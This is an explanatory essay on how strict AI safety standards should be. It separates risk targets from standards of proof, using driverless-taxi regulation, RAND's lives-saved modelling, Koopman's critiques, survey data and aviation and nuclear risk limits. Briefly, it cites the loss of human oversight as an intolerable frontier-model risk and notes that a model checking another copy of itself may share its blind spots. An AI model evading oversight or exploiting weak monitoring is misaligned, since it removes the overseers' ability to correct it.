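# Good-Enough or Near-Perfect Safety Standards for AI, and the Case for Caution When Data Are Scarce

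## How safe, and how sure: the two questions in a safety standard

A safety standard for artificial intelligence is a rule for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use. Governments write such rules into law, and companies adopt them for their own products. The rules apply to systems as different as self-driving cars and frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Self-driving cars do a job that people already do, and decades of accident statistics show how well people do it. Frontier models do many jobs, and there is usually no comparable record of human performance. Arguments about how strict the rules should be often treat two questions as one: how much risk a system may carry, and how sure anyone must be that it carries no more than that.

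Licensing a driverless taxi involves both questions. Zoox, which Amazon owns, has built a boxy taxi with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. American law generally forbids the sale of a car that does not meet the federal safety standards, and parts of those standards are written for cars with human drivers; one requires a brake pedal. So Zoox asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to exempt its taxi from parts of eight standards. At the end of July 2026 the agency agreed, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, according to TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA (2026) reasoned that the rules would otherwise keep off the market a vehicle with an overall safety level "at least equal" to that of a car that complies with all of them.

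That phrase sets a *safety target*, the level of risk a system must not exceed, but it doesn't set the *standard of proof*, which is how confident the decision-maker must be that the system meets the target. Critics attacked the proof. In ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Peter Kurdock of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that "there really was no data behind the promises". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, complained that most companies in the industry do not report how many miles their driverless cars cover, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. Both groups were asking for better evidence that the cars are as safe as their makers believe, not for safer cars than the law requires.

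A safety standard has a safety target and a standard of proof. The safety target, *R*, is the highest risk the rule allows, say in deaths per hundred million miles. Nobody knows a system's true risk, *r*, exactly, so the regulator permits the system if, given the evidence, the probability that *r* does not exceed *R* is at least *c*. This threshold, *c*, is the standard of proof. Regulators seldom put a number on *c*, but they always apply some threshold, however vague.

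Two hypothetical countries set different safety standards for driverless taxis. Northland requires 99% confidence that a taxi is no more dangerous than human drivers. Southland requires a tenth of the human risk, but only that the taxi more likely than not achieves it. A new taxi has excellent results over very few miles, and experts put the chance that its risk is below a tenth of the human level at 60%, and the chance that it is below the human level at 95%. Southland would allow it and Northland would not. An older model has driven far more miles, and its risk is almost certainly about half the human level, so Northland would allow it and Southland would not. Which country is stricter therefore depends on the evidence available about each taxi.

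"Good enough" and "perfect" are answers about the target. "Err toward caution" is mainly an answer about proof: it tells the regulator what to do while the evidence is thin, and it is compatible with almost any target. Northland's position is perfectly consistent, and a good many people who call for caution about AI hold something like it. They would settle for a modest level of safety if somebody could show it to them. (The separation is not quite clean, because one way of coping with doubt is to aim for a lower risk than one really needs, as engineers do when they build in a safety margin.)

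### Hazard, risk and who must do the proving

A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, such as a heavy vehicle moving among pedestrians or a model that can generate instructions for breaking into a computer network. *Risk* combines how often the harm is likely to happen with how bad it would be. The same hazard can therefore carry a large or small risk, depending on what people do about it.

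*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the law firm Baker Donelson's summary of the Zoox decision, Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its taxis off the road in bad weather and carry no unaccompanied child under eight. A cruder safeguard is a human in the front seat. When Uber and the British firm Wayve began selling self-driving rides in London in September 2026, every car had a licensed driver on board. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, attributes this to the type of licence the companies chose, not to technical need. Whatever the reason for a safeguard, a regulator should compare the target with the residual risk, since that is the risk the public will bear.

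The *burden of proof* determines whether the developer must show that a system is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. Zoox bore this burden when it applied for an exemption. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) explains that an applicant must state the legal basis for its request, supply the information the regulations call for, and give reasons why an exemption would serve the public interest. The current fleet of Waymo, the industry leader, has ordinary controls, so it did not need the approval that Zoox did, as TTNews notes. States and cities may ask for more, but at the federal level the agency has to find fault with such cars once they are on the road, through investigations and recalls.

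When evidence is scarce, who bears the burden of proof can matter more than anything else in a safety standard. If nobody can show that a system is safe or that it is dangerous, whoever bears the burden loses. The burden hardly matters when evidence is plentiful, because either side could then prove whether the system is safe.

### Why the target is never zero

A system's residual risk is zero only if nobody uses it. Any taxi on the road could hit someone. A model that can teach chemistry to a student can also teach some of it to a poisoner, and developers could rule that out completely only by making the model useless to the student. The British government's consultation paper on self-driving vehicles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions, even though it expects the cars to avoid the problems of tired, distracted or drunk human drivers.

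Keeping a system off the market leaves the existing risk in place. Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argued in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that waiting for perfect cars leaves "far-from-perfect human drivers" at the wheel in the meantime, and that perfection may be unattainable, or so expensive that the industry gives up. British risk regulators make a more general point in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, which says that the risk of harm is an unavoidable part of life and that society has to balance safety against the benefits it would otherwise forgo.

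This rules out zero risk as a target, but not a risk of one in a billion. People who want near-perfect safety from AI rarely mean zero risk, so pointing out that nothing is perfectly safe does not answer them. The useful question is how a regulator should choose a numerical limit, or a substitute for one.

### Ways of choosing a target

The most natural way to decide how safe a system should be is to compare it with what it replaces. For self-driving cars, that requires choosing which human driver to compare them with. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, put forward several options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the car would have to outperform overall. All respondents agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but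 they disagreed on which standard to use. An earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents thought this standard was too lax, and others doubted that cars could meet it. The present government has made the same choice in *Automated vehicles*. The competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

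A fleet of self-driving cars might also cut deaths overall while hitting more cyclists, so the British draft adds that the cars should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. Frontier models are harder to compare with what they replace. A model that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions has no single counterpart, and some of the harms people fear from it have no human equivalent with a known accident rate.

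A fixed numerical ceiling avoids that problem because it stays the same however careless the people the machine replaces were. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations use such ceilings. But someone has to choose the number and measure performance against it. The British government considered a numerical target for self-driving cars, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. It reasoned that British trials will be too small for some years to yield statistically significant results, and that collision figures come in only after the decision to allow a car on the road. Because meeting a numerical target would be hard to prove, the draft's test is instead whether a car behaves as a careful driver does, for example by anticipating hazards or adapting to the weather.

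The government believes that cars which behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. This is an inference, and it is weakest for risks that human drivers don't pose. In the same paper, the government warns that self-driving cars may bring such risks. A car could pass every test of careful driving and still fail in a way that no examiner has thought to check.

Another approach, called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), grew out of British law on safety at work. It sets no single number. Instead, the operator is expected to keep reducing the risk until further reduction stops being worth the trouble. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace regulator, divides risks into three regions, which its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* sets out for sites such as chemical plants. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and no ordinary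 benefit justifies them. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and the regulator will not usually press for further reduction. The tolerable region is in between, where a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The boundaries can differ between industries; in its 1992 document on nuclear power stations, HSE remarked that people accept some hazards more readily than others.

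The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" dates to a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The operator must take a precaution unless its cost is in *gross disproportion* to the risk it averts. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents *D* deaths a year, and the regulator values preventing a death at *V*. The operator may leave it out only if *C* is greater than *k* × *D* × *V*. The multiplier *k* is greater than one, so the test favors safety, but British practice has no agreed value for *k*.

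Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis, and its engineers expect them to cause 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. This risk is in the tolerable region. An extra sensor would halve it, preventing 0.1 deaths a year. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the sensor is worth £200,000 a year. It costs £400 a year per taxi, or £400,000 in all, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator takes *k* to be 3, the company must spend up to three times the benefit, or £600,000, so it must fit the sensor. If the sensor instead cost £1,000 a year per taxi, the total would be £1 million, five times the benefit. The company could then lawfully leave it off, and the risk would stay at 0.2 deaths a year.

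ALARP has an advantage over comparison because it requires makers to keep improving safety. In RAND's commentary, Kalra worried that if the law asks only for cars as safe as human drivers, makers may build them no safer than that. Under ALARP, makers whose cars are already safer than human drivers must still fit the sensor once it becomes cheap enough. ALARP's weakness is that it depends on *D*, which engineers can estimate from crashes for taxis. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many disasters a given safeguard on a frontier model prevents, so the result of the calculation would be a guess.

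### An old question

All these methods rely at some point on a judgement about how much risk people will accept. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from accident statistics. He assumed that the records reveal consistent patterns in the risks society has accepted, and that those preferences last long enough to guide decisions about new technology. His analysis suggested that people accept voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones, that they use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks, and that the risk they accept grows roughly with the cube of the benefit.

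The arithmetic did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's own data. They found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on three points, because they had dropped a fourth to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The points themselves were also uncertain. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while an equally defensible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results depended far too much on the assumptions, though they granted that Starr had hedged them properly.

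In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly, in a paper whose title began "How safe is safe enough?" Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters judged the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies. The group was small and hardly representative of the public, but its members thought most current risks were too high. This challenged the basic assumption of Starr's method, since people may live with a risk because they have no choice or no information, not necessarily because they find it acceptable.

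The same doubt applies to any rule that uses human drivers as its benchmark, since people may put up with the current number of road deaths without approving of it. A defender of such a rule can reply that it doesn't depend on their approval, because fewer deaths are better than more whatever people think of the current number.

The *good-enough standard* permits a system once its risk is tolerable, usually because the risk is lower than that of what the system replaces. A *near-perfect standard* permits a system only when its developer has shown that the risk is close to zero. People who favor caution worry more about uncertainty in the risk estimate than about the estimate itself. While data are scarce and the possible harm is serious, they would restrict a system first and learn more afterwards. They often invoke the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific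 certainty is no reason to postpone protection. Others would permit systems by default, put the burden of proof on whoever alleges serious harm, and correct mistakes as they come to light.

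## The case for accepting systems that are better than what they replace

Supporters of a good-enough standard start with the deaths that happen under existing systems, such as the more than 37,000 on American roads in 2016. Nobody can identify the passengers and pedestrians whom a safer car would have saved, so their deaths lead to no headlines or lawsuits, but they count as much as any others. Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, said in 2016 that "we can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect", and asked how many lives the wait might cost, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). On this view, regulators are as responsible for the harm that results from refusing a system as for the harm that results from approving one.

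The resulting rule is usually called *positive risk balance*. Under it, a self-driving car is acceptable if it does less harm overall than human drivers would. The phrase comes from a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 opposed licensing automated systems unless they promised "a positive balance of risks". The commission also accepted any risk that technology could not remove, so long as the balance stayed positive. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen describe these rules in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). United Nations and EU regulations on automated driving also use human performance as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025).

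Such a rule can be a minimum that forbids any car worse than human drivers but leaves a government free to ask for more. Supporters of a good-enough standard want meeting the rule to be sufficient as well. The German commission leaned toward this view when, according to a summary by the Australian transport research centre iMOVE, it called automated driving an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than people do. Most of the argument is about whether a positive balance is enough or only the first requirement.

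### *The Enemy of Good*

Kalra made the case in an earlier commentary and quantified it in 2017. *The Enemy of Good*, which she wrote with her RAND colleague David Groves, compares three policies that would let consumers have self-driving cars once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how many people would die on the roads in each future year with self-driving cars and without them. They did not try to forecast the inputs, which a user of the model has to supply: how much driving would grow anyway, how much safer ordinary cars become, how soon and how widely self-driving cars spread, how much extra travel they prompt, how safe they are at first and later on, and whether owners can upgrade the ones they already have.

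A simplified version of the calculation shows that nearly all the benefit arrives decades later, when self-driving cars are both common and much safer. If human drivers would cause *H* deaths in a year, and self-driving cars take over a share *a* of the miles and are safer by a fraction *s*, they save roughly *H* × *a* × *s* lives. With 40,000 deaths, that is 400 lives if the cars drive a tenth of the miles and are 10% safer, and 28,800 if they drive four-fifths of the miles and are 90% safer. The first 10% improvement brings very little benefit by itself, and extra travel could cancel it out. If people covered 20% more miles in cars that were 10% safer, deaths on those trips would rise by 8%.

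Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different combinations of inputs. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of them. In the long term, it did so in every one, and in many the difference exceeded half a million lives, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). RAND published two of these futures side by side:

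| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The gap of 520,000 lives comes mostly from the 20-year head start that early release gives the cars. Buyers adopt the later, better cars faster, but those cars still take until 2070 to reach the share of traffic that the early ones reach in 2060.

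Kalra and Groves assumed that self-driving cars improve largely by encountering new roads, weather and situations, so a large fleet improves much faster than a few test cars. In the two scenarios they published, releasing mediocre cars produces nearly perfect ones five years sooner than holding them back does. If that is right, there is little reason to wait, because waiting also delays the nearly perfect cars. Kalra and Groves looked for conditions in which waiting would cause no additional deaths, and found that the cars would have to improve quickly without wide use, which they thought implausible.

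The assumption is reasonable for rare events, which a small test fleet seldom encounters. But it supports *some* release more strongly than wide release. A few thousand taxis that their owner can update overnight, like those NHTSA allowed Zoox to build, also encounter many odd situations, while exposing fewer people to risk than a wide release would.

It would also be a mistake to treat 500 agreeing scenarios as 500 pieces of evidence, because early release starts with cars that are already safer than people and keep improving. More years of such cars will usually save more lives, whatever the other inputs. An online version of the model, RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), comes with a warning that the forces behind such projections are "deeply uncertain".

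If the benefit lies in the later decades, the arithmetic could also favor releasing a car slightly *worse* than human drivers, provided that it learned fast enough. Most supporters don't want that conclusion. Koopman and Widen consider this argument and object that it puts today's road users at extra risk for the sake of future ones, based on improvements that may never come. Positive risk balance blocks such a release, but the reason for blocking it has to come from outside the model, from a view about what a government may impose on people now for the benefit of others later.

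Kalra and Groves wrote that the 10% rule "may be too permissive given social expectations" about machines, and that a middle ground might save the most lives. Kalra told RAND that the right standard probably lay between cars just better than average and nearly perfect ones, because a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, which might lead to the greatest loss of life.

Kalra's spouse was then the co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle start-up, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this, said that neither he nor the companies had any influence on the report, and paid for the research from gifts and its own income. Her family tie to the industry is a good reason to examine the model's assumptions closely, which anyone can do because RAND put the model online.

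### When the estimate is wrong

The weakest of those assumptions concerns the 10% figure. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that Kalra and Groves treated a car's safety at release as perfectly known. In practice a regulator has an estimate, often a poor one, because proving a car's safety by test-driving could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles, as Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*. Kalra herself asked how anyone could tell, before wide use, that a car had reached a given level of safety.

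Suppose a fleet is about to take over driving in which people would cause 4,000 deaths a year. If the cars are 10% safer, as their maker estimates, they save 400 lives. If the estimate is wrong and they are 25% more dangerous, they cost 1,000. Let *p* be the chance that it is wrong in this way. Release saves lives on average as long as

(1 − *p*) × 400 > *p* × 1,000,

which means that *p* must be below 400/1,400, or about 29%.

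A regulator who wants to minimize expected deaths in that year therefore needs to be at least 71% sure that the cars are the safer kind. This standard of proof follows from the sizes of the possible gain and loss, and it is much lower than the 99% that the imaginary Northland required. If there were a 5% chance that the cars were the more dangerous kind, Northland would refuse the fleet and fail to save an average of 330 lives a year (95% of 400, less 5% of 1,000).

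The 29% depends on a guess about how dangerous the cars would be in the bad case. If they were twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would cause 4,000 extra deaths, and release would break even at a 9% chance of error. A larger estimated safety margin raises the chance of error that a regulator could tolerate. A car that its maker believes to be 50% safer would save 2,000 lives if the maker is right, so against a possible loss of 1,000, the regulator could tolerate a 67% chance of error. Asking for an estimated margin above 10% can therefore make sense even to someone who thinks 10% would be enough if it were certain. Kalra and Groves could reply that one year is too short a period, because early release also helps the cars improve in later years. That is true in the good case, but in the bad case the cars may improve too slowly to make up for the deaths, or the government may ban them.

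Koopman and Wagner also accept that developers will have to release cars while the error bars still include unacceptable results. But they ask for as much testing as is practicable, sound engineering, a safety culture, and close monitoring after release that covers near misses as well as crashes. They also require the developer to expect the car to meet its target from the start, rather than release a poor one and plan to fix it later. This is a good-enough standard with conditions, and it gives more weight to uncertainty than the RAND model does.

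The same calculation works for a frontier model only if a record of human performance can replace the figure of 4,000 deaths. A hospital, for example, can compare a model's diagnostic errors with those of its doctors.

Even for cars, it is hard to say what the machine replaces. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A self-driving taxi that keeps to easy streets could therefore have a better record than the average driver but a worse one than people driving on those same streets. They also describe what they call a *risk subsidy*. Suppose that over some distance people in the present, ageing fleet cause 100 crashes, people in new cars with automatic emergency braking would cause 80, and a computer driving the same new cars causes 90. The maker can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement,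 although the computer has made the new car more dangerous. A defender of the computer can reply that the old fleet is what people actually drive, so the computer-driven cars still prevent ten crashes. But a government that could get the brakes without the computer would prevent 20 crashes instead of 10.

### Averages and the people in them

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University for about 30 years, raises another objection, which would hold even if everyone knew the average exactly. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that computers take over all driving tomorrow and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every one of the 10,000 is a child in a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen. Hardly anyone would call that outcome an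 unqualified success, but it would be one if safety required only a positive risk balance.

In his second example, which is less sensational and harder to dismiss, robotaxi passengers face no risk, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Since about 7,500 pedestrians died in 2022, total deaths would drop from around 40,000 to fewer than 23,000. The drop would benefit people who can afford the ride, while more pedestrians would die.

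Koopman calls such patterns *risk hot spots*, and real robotaxis have shown milder ones. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then lost track of her and dragged her as it pulled over. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis getting in its way, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district where emergency crews are especially busy. Nobody showed that any of these delays had injured anyone, so they would barely affect a count of deaths per mile. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all these mistakes too.

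Koopman proposes setting several minimum requirements instead of optimizing one number. Positive risk balance is one of them. A car should also drive defensively, obey the rules of the road unless there is good reason not to, avoid conduct that would cost a person their licence, and avoid putting substantially greater risk on any identifiable group of road users. Manufacturers should follow the industry's own safety standards, and the cars should not make travel as a whole more dangerous by drawing people away from buses and trains, which are safer. A car that fails any requirement is unacceptable, however well it does on the others. Koopman sees no reason to demand perfection from a car that meets them all, so he too defends a good-enough standard, with more conditions than Kalra and Groves considered.

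A regulator can check some of these conditions before there are enough deaths to count. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told Congress that a company should remove the human safety driver only if its cars conform to industry standards, do not shift risk onto vulnerable groups and do not drive in ways that would be negligent for a human driver. He saw comparison with human crash rates as a long-term measure with limited predictive power early on.

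A defender of averages can answer that the school-crossing story is persuasive largely because engineers could obviously fix the fault it describes. Nobody has to choose between 10,000 dead children and 40,000 other deaths if engineers can make the cars stop at red lights. If nobody could fix the fault, the choice would be far harder than the story suggests, because the people the cars save also include children. Koopman partly concedes the point in a note, saying that acceptance will start with "potentially not-quite-as-many" lives saved. His extra requirements may lead to more deaths whenever they delay a car that would have reduced the total.

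The requirements still leave trade-offs. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which many people would refuse despite the 900 lives saved. Koopman forbids only a "substantive" increase, so if the car killed only five more pedestrians, someone would still have to decide whether that was too many. Consent does support his view. Passengers choose to get into the car and benefit from the ride, while pedestrians bear the risk without either, which is a fair reason to weigh an added pedestrian death more heavily than a simple sum would.

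### What people ask of machines

Most people say they would want much more than a 10% improvement before riding in a self-driving car. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies of 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel used a slider to show how many of the average driver's accidents a car would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver for a company such as Uber. They also estimated how many accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did.

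Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would be prevented if everyone drove like them, and the better people thought they drove, the safer they wanted the car to be. Respondents also held self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers, at least at the upper levels of safety.

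The slider in that study didn't let people rate themselves worse than average, so the researchers asked another 896 people to rank drivers by percentile. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of Americans. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many respondents must have been wrong.

In the third study, with 1,925 people on an online work platform, the researchers tried to correct the error by telling half the participants that most people overrate themselves, including at driving. These participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, while the rest placed themselves at the 73rd. They also demanded less safety from human drivers than the rest did, but not detectably less from self-driving cars. Across the whole study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

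These answers are about imaginary rides, and Shariff and colleagues warn that actual behavior could differ a lot. The numbers are also less extreme than they appear. A car at the 79th percentile drives like a fairly good human driver, which is far from perfect. The researchers suspect that many people in the first study also read that scale as a ranking, which would mean they wanted less than the figures suggest.

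Some of the demand for extra safety is reasonable. Suppose that nine drivers out of ten have one crash each over some period and the tenth has eleven, for an average of two. A self-driving car 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes, which is 80% more than each of the nine careful drivers. If such cars replaced all ten drivers, crashes would fall from 20 to 18. But the nine careful drivers would be right to prefer their own driving, though they might still want the tenth to switch.

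Other surveys have found still higher demands. A 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Koopman and Widen, found that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that a broadly acceptable one would have to be a hundred times as safe. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) notes that researchers usually ask people how risky they find self-driving cars, but rarely how risky they find the human drivers around them. It also cites a finding that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favorably than regular drivers did. If that holds up, the people Koopman worries about most may be among the more willing to accept the cars.

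### Backlash as a reason for a stricter target

Shariff and colleagues advise policymakers to take the public's more irrational biases into account when designing policy, but not to adopt them. Their surveys give little direct support to a stricter legal limit, because respondents said whether they would ride, not whether the government should let others ride. A person who wants a safer car can wait for one while others go ahead. Pedestrians are again the exception, because they cannot opt out of the risk from other people's taxis.

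Kalra makes the better argument for strictness, which is that an angry public might shut the technology down. Koopman offered Congress the precedent of the American railways. As he understands it, lax regulation and a series of deadly accidents more than a century ago led to a backlash that held back innovation for decades. Public opinion therefore affects the consequences of a safety standard, so even someone who thinks the public is mistaken has to take it into account.

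How much strictness the risk of a backlash justifies depends on how likely and how severe the backlash would be. In RAND's two futures, assume that a backlash after early release would cut the lives saved by 2070 from 1.1 million to 200,000, and that delayed release carries no such danger. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of backlash exceeded about 58%. A much less likely or less severe backlash could justify a delay of a year or two, but a 20-year wait for near-perfection is justified only if a backlash would be both probable and lasting.

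A lower average risk might not prevent the backlash. If human drivers would have caused 4,000 deaths a year, a fleet 90% safer would still cause 400, and one is enough to dominate the news. Shariff and colleagues note that none of the other estimated 37,000 American road deaths in 2018 drew nearly as much attention as the one an Uber test car caused in Arizona. They also cite experiments on *betrayal aversion*, the particular anger people feel when a safety device causes harm. Participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm itself. Companies that promise to eliminate 90% of road deaths invite the same reaction, and Shariff and colleagues suggest that they talk more about convenience and less about safety. Koopman's rules on conduct address the problem more directly than a stricter limit on average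 risk would, since people can more readily forgive a crash that a good driver could not have avoided than one in which the car ran a red light outside a school.

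## The case for near-perfect safety before deployment

Self-driving cars may crash less often than human drivers and still pose a danger that human drivers don't, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and one flaw can affect them all. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, in the crash that Koopman and Widen described. A shared flaw can affect many more machines than that. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

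Supporters of a near-perfect standard think that averages hide the danger of many systems failing at once. Suppose a million cars meet a rare mixture of low sun and wet road on the same evening. If people are driving, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of crashing, there will be about 1,000 crashes. If one model is driving all the cars, and has a one-in-1,000 chance of being unable to handle the conditions, there will probably be no crashes, but there could be a million. The expected number is 1,000 in both cases, but no country has enough ambulances for a million crashes in one evening.

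The harms people fear from frontier models are larger still. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, include attacks with biological or nuclear weapons and the loss of human oversight among the risks that need firm limits. When the possible harm is this large, even a small chance of it can outweigh considerable benefits. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 million people means 100,000 expected deaths, about two and a half times the number of people killed on American roads each year.

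Supporters also appeal to precedent. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. They found that governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that their products stay within it, whereas AI developers mostly governed themselves. Such rules often arrived only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed, and Behrens and Özcan want AI rules in place before a comparable disaster. How much these precedents support a near-perfect standard depends on what the industries' well-known safety figures cover.

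### One in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets stricter limits for failures that would do more harm. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a failure that significantly reduces safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill a few passengers about once in ten million. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

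That last limit applies to each *failure condition*, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the aircraft as a whole. It goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Checking that all hazards together stayed below this total proved impractical, so the regulators chose a round number and assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number.

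Testing a single aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so engineers instead calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of two computers, each of which fails about once in 100,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, the chance that both fail is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion, which is ten times better than the limit of one in a billion. But multiplying works only if the failures are independent. If a water leak could disable both computers once in ten million hours, the design is at least 100 times worse than the limit.

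The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic, with very narrow exceptions. This rule would be hard to apply to AI. If a developer uses one copy of a model to check another, both copies may have the same blind spot, so their failures might have to count as one.

The calculation also leaves out the mistakes of pilots and mechanics, which the FAA considers infeasible to quantify. For complex software, where testing every possible state may be impossible, the FAA instead accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, with more rigor for more dangerous functions. A frontier model is more like this software than like a pump whose failures engineers have counted for decades. The FAA adds that meeting the number is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen, and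 that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

The method can fail when engineers misjudge what a fault will do. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a single faulty sensor on each plane set off software that pushed the nose down. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and correct it. Congress later told the FAA to make applicants document such assumptions about pilots' response times, and the FAA carried out that instruction in the 2024 guidance.

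### The nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals for people living near nuclear power plants. For an average person within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. The NRC's history of these goals, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, gives the yearly limits now used for advanced reactors as five in ten million for sudden death and two in a million for cancer death. The first limit implies that about five people in 10,000 die in accidents each year. The commission chose 0.1% because it judged that people would have no special concern about living near a plant that added so little risk.

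Regulators cannot count such rare deaths either, so they use two substitute limits: serious damage to the reactor core no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radiation no more than once in 100,000. The second limit follows from the first if the containment building fails in one in ten core accidents, the worst performance that the NRC's advisory committee would accept.

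Operators estimate these frequencies with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths that end in a damaged core. If a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its generators then fail one time in 100, and its last cooling system fails one time in 1,000, that path leads to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 core accidents a year, or one in a million years.

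Behrens and Özcan overstate the role of the core-damage figure when they describe it as something American operators have to demonstrate. The NRC decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Plants had to comply with engineering rules, and the goals helped the commission judge whether those rules were strict enough. Risk estimates do have a formal role in the NRC's 2026 framework for new reactors. Applicants have to show an appropriate level of safety using comprehensive risk metrics that the commission accepts, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

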